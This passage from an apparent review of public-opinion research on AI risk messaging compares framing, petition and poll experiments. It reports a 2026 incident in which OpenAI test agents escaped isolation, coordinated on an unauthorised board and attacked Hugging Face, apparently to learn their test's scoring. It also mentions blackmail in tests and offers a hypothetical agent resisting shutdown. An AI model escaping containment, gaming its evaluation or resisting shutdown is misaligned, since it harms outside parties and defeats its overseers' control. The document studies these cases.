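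Bingaman and colleagues acknowledge that a single sentence is a weak test of the effect news coverage can have. Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen later used articles about AI's benefits or risks, and reported in *Science Communication* in 2025 that framing affects Americans' support for developing AI. Hou and colleagues cite this result as a reason for using explicit warnings. In all three experiments, people who changed their minds may have been responding sensibly to new information. Learning that AI models attempted blackmail in a test is a reason to trust safety tests less, whereas reading "thinks" instead of "processes" adds no information about what AI can do.

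### Changing only the comparison

A comparison such as "AI is like nuclear weapons" makes no specific factual claims about AI, but readers may infer some, including false ones about how easily inspectors could find a dangerous system. One of the warnings that Hou and colleagues used included the sentence that AI may soon "rival the immense power of nuclear weapons". But that comparison was one sentence in several pages of other alarming material, so nobody can tell whether it contributed to the change in opinion.

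Some experiments have isolated the effect of comparing a chatbot to something else. Anthis and colleagues cite research in which people were told that a chatbot was like, for example, a book, a dog, a toddler or a trained professional, to see how warm and competent they would find it. Cheng and colleagues cite a finding that people generally prefer AI when the metaphor suggests lower competence, perhaps because they then expect less. These studies are about a single product, and people can correct a misleading description of it by using it themselves. They can't check a comparison between AI and nuclear weapons that way.

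To test the comparisons used in the public debate, researchers could give everyone the same paragraph about what AI can do and what might go wrong. Some groups would also read a sentence comparing AI to electricity, nuclear weapons or a new species, while one group would read no comparison. None of the public opinion experiments described above did this. The researchers would need to ask people what they had inferred about AI as well as how worried they were, because a comparison could raise concern while giving readers a false idea of how the danger arises.

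Such a study would need about 540 people in each of its four groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a comparison's effect, if that effect were as large as the difference between Bingaman and colleagues' two claims. To have the same chance of detecting an effect half that size, it would need four times as many people, or more than 8,600 in total.

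## Which explanations people follow and find plausible

Someone who reads that AI agents might one day resist being switched off may understand the argument, meaning they can repeat it correctly. They may also believe it, worry about it, or act on it, for example by signing a petition. None of these responses guarantees the others. A reader may understand the argument and still reject it. Someone else may sign the petition because they fear for their job, without ever having heard of AI agents. Researchers who run message tests, which show people different messages and measure their reactions, often measure one of these four outcomes and draw conclusions about the rest.

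### Jobs and children ahead of extinction

Much of the case for talking about jobs and children instead of extinction rests on *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. The researchers want to build public pressure for AI rules, including rules against catastrophe, and were looking for messages that would make people sign a petition or contact their representative. They wrote 18 messages of similar length, three each on children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction.

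Each respondent answered 15 questions. Each question showed four of the messages, chosen at random, and the respondent picked the most and least compelling. This method is called maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff. A message scores around zero if people pick it as most compelling about as often as least compelling.

Messages about jobs had the highest average score. Those about children also did well, and their scores varied least from one message to another. Existential risk came last overall and was the worst or second-worst theme for most demographic groups, although people aged 18 to 24 placed it fourth of six. All these averages need caution because each theme had only three messages, so one message could change the result. Mental health would have averaged zero without one very low-scoring message, about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real. The low score for existential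 risk may also partly reflect how its messages were worded.

MaxDiff also measures only relative appeal, so some of the 18 messages would come first and others last even if all of them, or none, made people want to act. Separate ratings give a less discouraging picture of extinction as a theme. In October 2025, Travis M. had 403 Americans rate 16 concerns about AI from 0 to 4 for *Study Report*, an article on the website Clearer Thinking. Superintelligence came 13th, far behind misinformation in first place and lost jobs in fourth, but its average rating was still above 2 ("somewhat concerned").

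Trippenbach and colleagues propose three psychological barriers to messages about extinction. People avoid reminders of their own death. They underestimate exponential growth, so forecasts of rapidly accelerating AI feel unrealistic. They also engage poorly with dangers they cannot connect to their own lives. The researchers acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence of these barriers in the case of AI.

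Their results fit the idea that people feel no personal connection to extinction better than the idea that they avoid thinking about death. Weapons of mass destruction also remind people of death, and when focus groups discussed children, participants kept mentioning teenagers who had killed themselves after using chatbots. Yet both themes scored higher than extinction. *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, did affect public opinion. The researchers think it succeeded because many viewers remembered the Second World War and everyone had seen pictures of Hiroshima. If they are right, a warning about AI might become more persuasive once people can connect it with a real event.

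The test's ranking does not measure whether respondents understood the messages. They may find a sentence about jobs compelling simply because it is easy to agree with. The ranking also does not measure whether they would act on a message, since choosing one in a survey takes little effort.

### When people could sign a real petition

*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment, which surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024 and gave people something to sign. Some read an invented politician's statement about how automation and AI would affect the economy. An optimistic version promised higher productivity and new jobs, a pessimistic one predicted fewer jobs and worse working conditions, and a balanced one combined the two. A control group read no statement.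 The experiment therefore tested political arguments about jobs, not neutral information.

Respondents read a three-paragraph statement and had to answer questions about it correctly before they could continue. They could go back to reread it. Only 58.7% made no mistakes, so many people can misunderstand at least one point in even a short text about a familiar subject.

The table shows how each statement changed people's answers, in percentage points compared with the control group. In that group, 64% wanted politicians to intervene and 45% were willing to sign a petition.

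| Statement | Want politicians to intervene | Mention job losses as a reason | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −2.9 | −3.0 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | +5.5 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +12.1 | No significant change |

Reading that AI would destroy jobs made people want politicians to act, but it did not make them more willing to sign a petition, even though one of the petitions on offer was pessimistic. None of the statements significantly changed how likely people thought they were to lose their own job to technology. The researchers surveyed 2,991 of the respondents again about two months later and found no remaining difference between the groups in their demand for intervention.

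The paper's subtitle, *Politicizing AI Reduces Mobilization Potential*, is too broad, because only the optimistic and balanced statements reduced willingness to sign a petition. Still, the experiment is a reason not to assume that a favourite message will motivate people. Almost 43% of the whole sample said they would sign, but about 3% did. The survey company allowed the link only at the end of the questionnaire, so some people may have lost interest by then. In the focus groups that Trippenbach and colleagues describe, participants often thought it was up to them to retrain or protect their position, which suggests another reason why worry about jobs may not lead to political action.

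### Small changes of mind

*What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes the research group AI Impacts' 2024 poll of about 570 Americans, conducted in four rounds. The 500 participants in the largest round estimated how likely very advanced AI was to cause human extinction or substantial disempowerment. They then read one of eleven arguments, said whether they understood it and how compelling it was, and estimated the probability again.

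Ten of the arguments gave a reason to fear AI, such as that it would resemble a second intelligent species or give people catastrophic tools, or that events would move too fast to control. The eleventh was a control. The pollsters introduced it as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but its only claim was that AI might contribute substantially to music production.

In the first round, each argument came with counterarguments, and 21 people lowered their estimate, seven raised it and 12 kept it the same. The pollsters then removed the counterarguments for the main round, in which 20% of people raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% did not change it. The average rise was about 1.3 percentage points. If the roughly 175 people who changed their answers had moved up or down at random, a split at least this uneven would happen about once in 15 times. So the poll is weak evidence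 that the arguments changed beliefs at all, and good evidence that a single short argument does not change them much.

The way people entered their answers also had a large effect. People who chose from buttons gave lower probabilities, perhaps because two of the buttons covered figures below 5% and made such answers seem normal. People who used a slider changed their estimates more often in both directions, probably because it is hard to select the same number twice, so some of these changes did not reflect a change of mind.

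Arguments about human activity getting out of hand raised estimates the most, and the argument from expert opinion did worst. Only about 45 people read each argument, so this order is unreliable. Expert opinion may have come last because the argument mentioned experts who put the chance of extinction at, for example, 5%, whereas participants had started with an average of 24% and a median of 11%. As a commenter on the post suggested, many people who trusted the experts would have had to lower their estimates.

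A "compelling" rating can mean very little. The control argument, a text about music, contained no reason to fear AI, yet people rated it the third most compelling of the eleven. One participant gave an argument four out of five and then cut their probability estimate from 26% to zero. The question about understanding was not much better, because it relied on people's own judgement, and someone who had misread an argument could sincerely answer yes.

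A longer explanation may change people's views more. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed people before and after a Harvard event about Yudkowsky and Soares's book. The audience heard a 13-minute talk by Soares and a 35-minute conversation in which Kestin raised counterarguments, and then asked questions. Among the 89 people who answered both surveys, the average estimate of the probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 15 who had known little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimate and none raised it.

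There was no comparison group, one of the two researchers was the speaker, and the audience had chosen to attend a talk on extinction and already thought it about as likely as not. Still, the counterarguments did not reverse the effect, whereas they apparently did in AI Impacts' first round. One difference is that Soares could reply to them, much as the company's expert in Johnson's asbestos experiment reduced the effect of criticism by answering it in advance.

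Newcomers at Harvard also became more confident, by an average of 0.8 points on a five-point scale. They did not necessarily understand the argument better. In the Japanese caesium survey, people who felt informed rarely answered correctly. In AI Impacts' first round, the people who became less worried had read both sides, so they may have understood the issue better than those who read only one. A campaigner who counts only increases in belief would record their response as a failure.

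### Vivid stories and frightening articles

Campaigners often hear that they should tell stories about individuals. Tabi Ward tested this with 1,794 people from the United States, Britain and Australia, as described in the forum post *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*. The researchers drafted stories with ChatGPT in June 2023 on subjects such as deepfakes, biased facial recognition, harmful chatbots and AI-designed chemical weapons. One version of each story followed a single victim, and the other gave statistics about many. Each participant rated their concern about AI risks before and after reading one story.

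Concern rose after every kind of story, although some of that rise could come from answering the same questions twice. This problem does not affect the comparison between versions, in which stories about one victim raised concern by 0.06 points more than statistics did, a statistically significant (P = 0.016) but very small difference. Ward and colleagues attribute the difference to vividness, because it almost disappeared when they accounted for how vivid people found the stories. A caption in the post that says stories about individuals seemed less vivid is probably a mistake, since it contradicts the main text. The most compelling story, about a victim of an AI-designed nerve agent, was the only one that described something that had not happened.

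Longer explanations with examples had no clear effect on concern in the survey for Clearer Thinking. Half of the participants read one sentence about each concern, and the others also read a paragraph or more. The longer text on superintelligence, for instance, described a billion copies of a system smarter than any person being told to make as much money as possible. Participants who read the full descriptions were 0.14 points more concerned on the scale from 0 to 4, which was not statistically significant. Travis M. concludes that more vivid descriptions did not reliably raise concern. But with 403 participants, the survey could easily have missed an effect as small as the one Ward found, so the two studies are compatible, and neither gives much reason to expect a story to change opinions greatly.

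The tone of an article may matter more. For a master's dissertation at Oxford, Johanna assigned 1,200 Americans to four groups and asked them questions modelled on polls from 2023. Three groups each read an article saying that future AI might cause a catastrophe through misuse or loss of control. One article focused on the dangers, another was more hopeful and described efforts to reduce them, and the third moved from fear to hope. The control group read no article.

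The frightening article raised perceived risk most. After reading it, 9% of people called the existential risk "extremely high", compared with 2% in the control group, and the share who called it "extremely low" was a third of the control group's. It also produced the most support for a six-month pause in some AI development. All three articles increased support for regulation by a federal agency, with no significant differences between them. The data do not establish the claim in an automatic summary on the same page that the hopeful article created greater support.

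Readers found the frightening article less credible than the others, and this partly offset its effect on perceived risk. Readers of the hopeful article thought regulation would work better, which may explain why it did at least as well on regulation as the frightening one. The study used only one article of each kind, so something other than emotion could have caused the differences. Johanna also warns that the study tested too many things without firm hypotheses.

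The frightening and hopeful articles both slightly increased people's intention to read or talk about AI risk. Wilson's *Effective AI Outreach* reports a similar effect in a smaller pilot with 100 participants, where short explanations raised concern about AI and support for regulating it. Participants in either study could want a regulator without understanding how AI might escape control, because they only needed to believe that something serious could go wrong.

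### What happened at Hugging Face

AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026, and Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), the company learned only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, and then moved to contain them.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* on 26 August. It reported that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack, which METR thought was mainly an attempt to learn how the test's scoring system worked. An early account in Fortune, relayed in a newsletter by MF Strategies, had instead said the models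 were trying to steal the answers, so speakers who learned the story in July may still be giving the wrong motive.

The incident shows that agents can leave a test environment, cooperate on a large scale and attack an outside company without instructions from a person, and that the developer can take a week to notice. It doesn't show that the agents wanted to harm people or gain power, because trying to find out how a test is scored requires neither. It also doesn't show that people could not have stopped more capable agents, or how likely such agents are to cause deaths. Those are still predictions, though the incident makes some of the steps they depend on easier to believe.

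### The incident in front of focus groups

The research firm Engagious tested two scripts on groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women, who turned a dial to record their reactions as they listened. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes a first round on 28 and 29 July and a second on 13 and 20 August. Both scripts were meant to start with current problems such as lost jobs, data centres and harm to children, go on to possible catastrophes, and end with proposals for regulation.

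To make the catastrophes believable, the first script cited warnings by Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. Listeners may have discounted the warnings because all three men have a stake in AI, though the firm does not give this as the reason. AI Impacts' argument from expert opinion had also done badly, though it was tested with a different method and relied on a different kind of authority.

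For the second round, Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with a simple account of the Hugging Face attack. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. Engagious reported that the change had a "sizable persuasive effect" and that people no longer dismissed the future risks as scaremongering. This fits the idea that warnings about AI had lacked a real example. The account could not have used METR's report, which came out six days after the last session.

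Other things besides the incident changed between the rounds. The second script also admitted that the risks sounded like science fiction, and it replaced the claim that AI makes people "dumber" with the more popular claim that it is dehumanising. The news about AI had also changed. Engagious did not assign people to the scripts at random, and it does not report the number of participants, the size of the effect or who paid for the work. It should name the funder, because a client who wanted regulation would have welcomed the conclusion that there is "a compelling narrative in support of safety guardrails". The effect of the incident still needs a randomised test, which these groups give good reason to run.

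Participants in the first round supported the proposed rules whether or not they worried about a future catastrophe. The rules included government testing of AI systems, mandatory incident reports and an off switch. A speaker who only wants support for these rules may therefore not need to persuade anyone that AI could cause a catastrophe. Because the script named the catastrophic risks openly, it also avoids the objection that campaigners hide their main purpose behind concerns about jobs and children.

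After hearing about the Hugging Face incident, participants mentioned films such as *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *Terminator*. Films can help people imagine software that acts against its makers, but they may also suggest a false motive for the software. Trippenbach and colleagues had warned that films distort people's idea of what AI can do. Participants who found the incident alarming might have followed the explanation, or they might have been reacting to a film plot it reminded them of.

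According to Marketplace's *Only in San Francisco* (2026), worries about losing control of AI entered the national conversation after the attack, the resignation of an Anthropic researcher and alarming estimates from other insiders. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports that in a Politico poll of 2,064 US adults from 13 to 15 September, 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. Republicans and Democrats were equally likely (17%) to choose the most extreme answer.

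The pollster David Shor, quoted by thezvi in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, found that 64% of voters thought it at least somewhat likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival, but AI still ranked only 22nd of 39 issues in importance. Shor also said that AI's importance to voters had risen as much in one week as in the previous year. That week followed the researcher's resignation and came about two months after the attack, so the attack alone can't explain the rise.

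### One risk explained three ways

The studies cover the four outcomes unevenly, though a speaker choosing an explanation would want to know its effect on all of them. The table's action column also includes support for a rule or priority, although supporting a rule is easier than campaigning for it.

| Study | Understanding | Belief | Concern | Support or action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trippenbach and colleagues | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured | Which message might prompt action |
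| Battiston and colleagues | Questions about the text | Chance of losing one's own job | Not measured | Policy demands and petitions |
| AI Impacts | People's own judgement | Probability of catastrophe | Not measured | Not measured |
| Kestin and Soares | Not measured | Probability of catastrophe | Not measured | Whether AI risk should be a global priority |
| Ward and colleagues | Not measured | Not measured | Rating of concern | Not measured |
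| Travis M. | Not measured | Not measured | Rating of concern | Not measured |
| Johanna | Not measured | Likelihood of catastrophe | Perceived level of risk | Support for rules, plans to read and talk |
| Engagious | Not measured | Whether catastrophe seemed plausible | Reactions to the scripts | Support for rules |

A speaker could explain in abstract terms how people might lose control of an AI agent: "An agent that works towards a goal may treat any attempt to stop it as an obstacle, and look for a way round." Listeners can apply this reasoning to new cases, and it can be accurate without invented detail. But it gives them no grounds for thinking that a real system would behave this way. The small shifts in AI Impacts' poll suggest that it would change few people's minds.

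A vivid version could be: "At three in the morning, an engineer tries to shut down the agent that runs her city's water supply. It has already locked her out, because a shutdown would make it miss its target. By breakfast, the taps in the hospital are dry." Ward's results suggest that this version might worry people slightly more. But listeners may take the story as a prediction, or dismiss the whole danger because they assume any water company would have a manual valve. The speaker should at least say that the story is invented.

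An explanation based on the incident could be: "In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment and broke into another company's systems, although nobody had told them to. More capable agents might do this somewhere more dangerous and be harder to stop." The listener can check the first sentence, which probably makes this version the most plausible of the three, though the second sentence is still a forecast. She may also conclude that companies simply need better security. This wouldn't mean she had misunderstood, since Kapoor and Narayanan, who have studied the incident, largely agree with her.

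It is probably best to describe the incident first and then give the abstract sentence, because the incident shows that agents can act against their developers' wishes and the abstract sentence explains why it might happen again. The speaker could check whether a listener has understood by asking her what the agents were trying to do. If she answers that they wanted to harm people, she has drawn a false conclusion from the incident, but the explanation would still look successful in a survey that measured only how worried she was.
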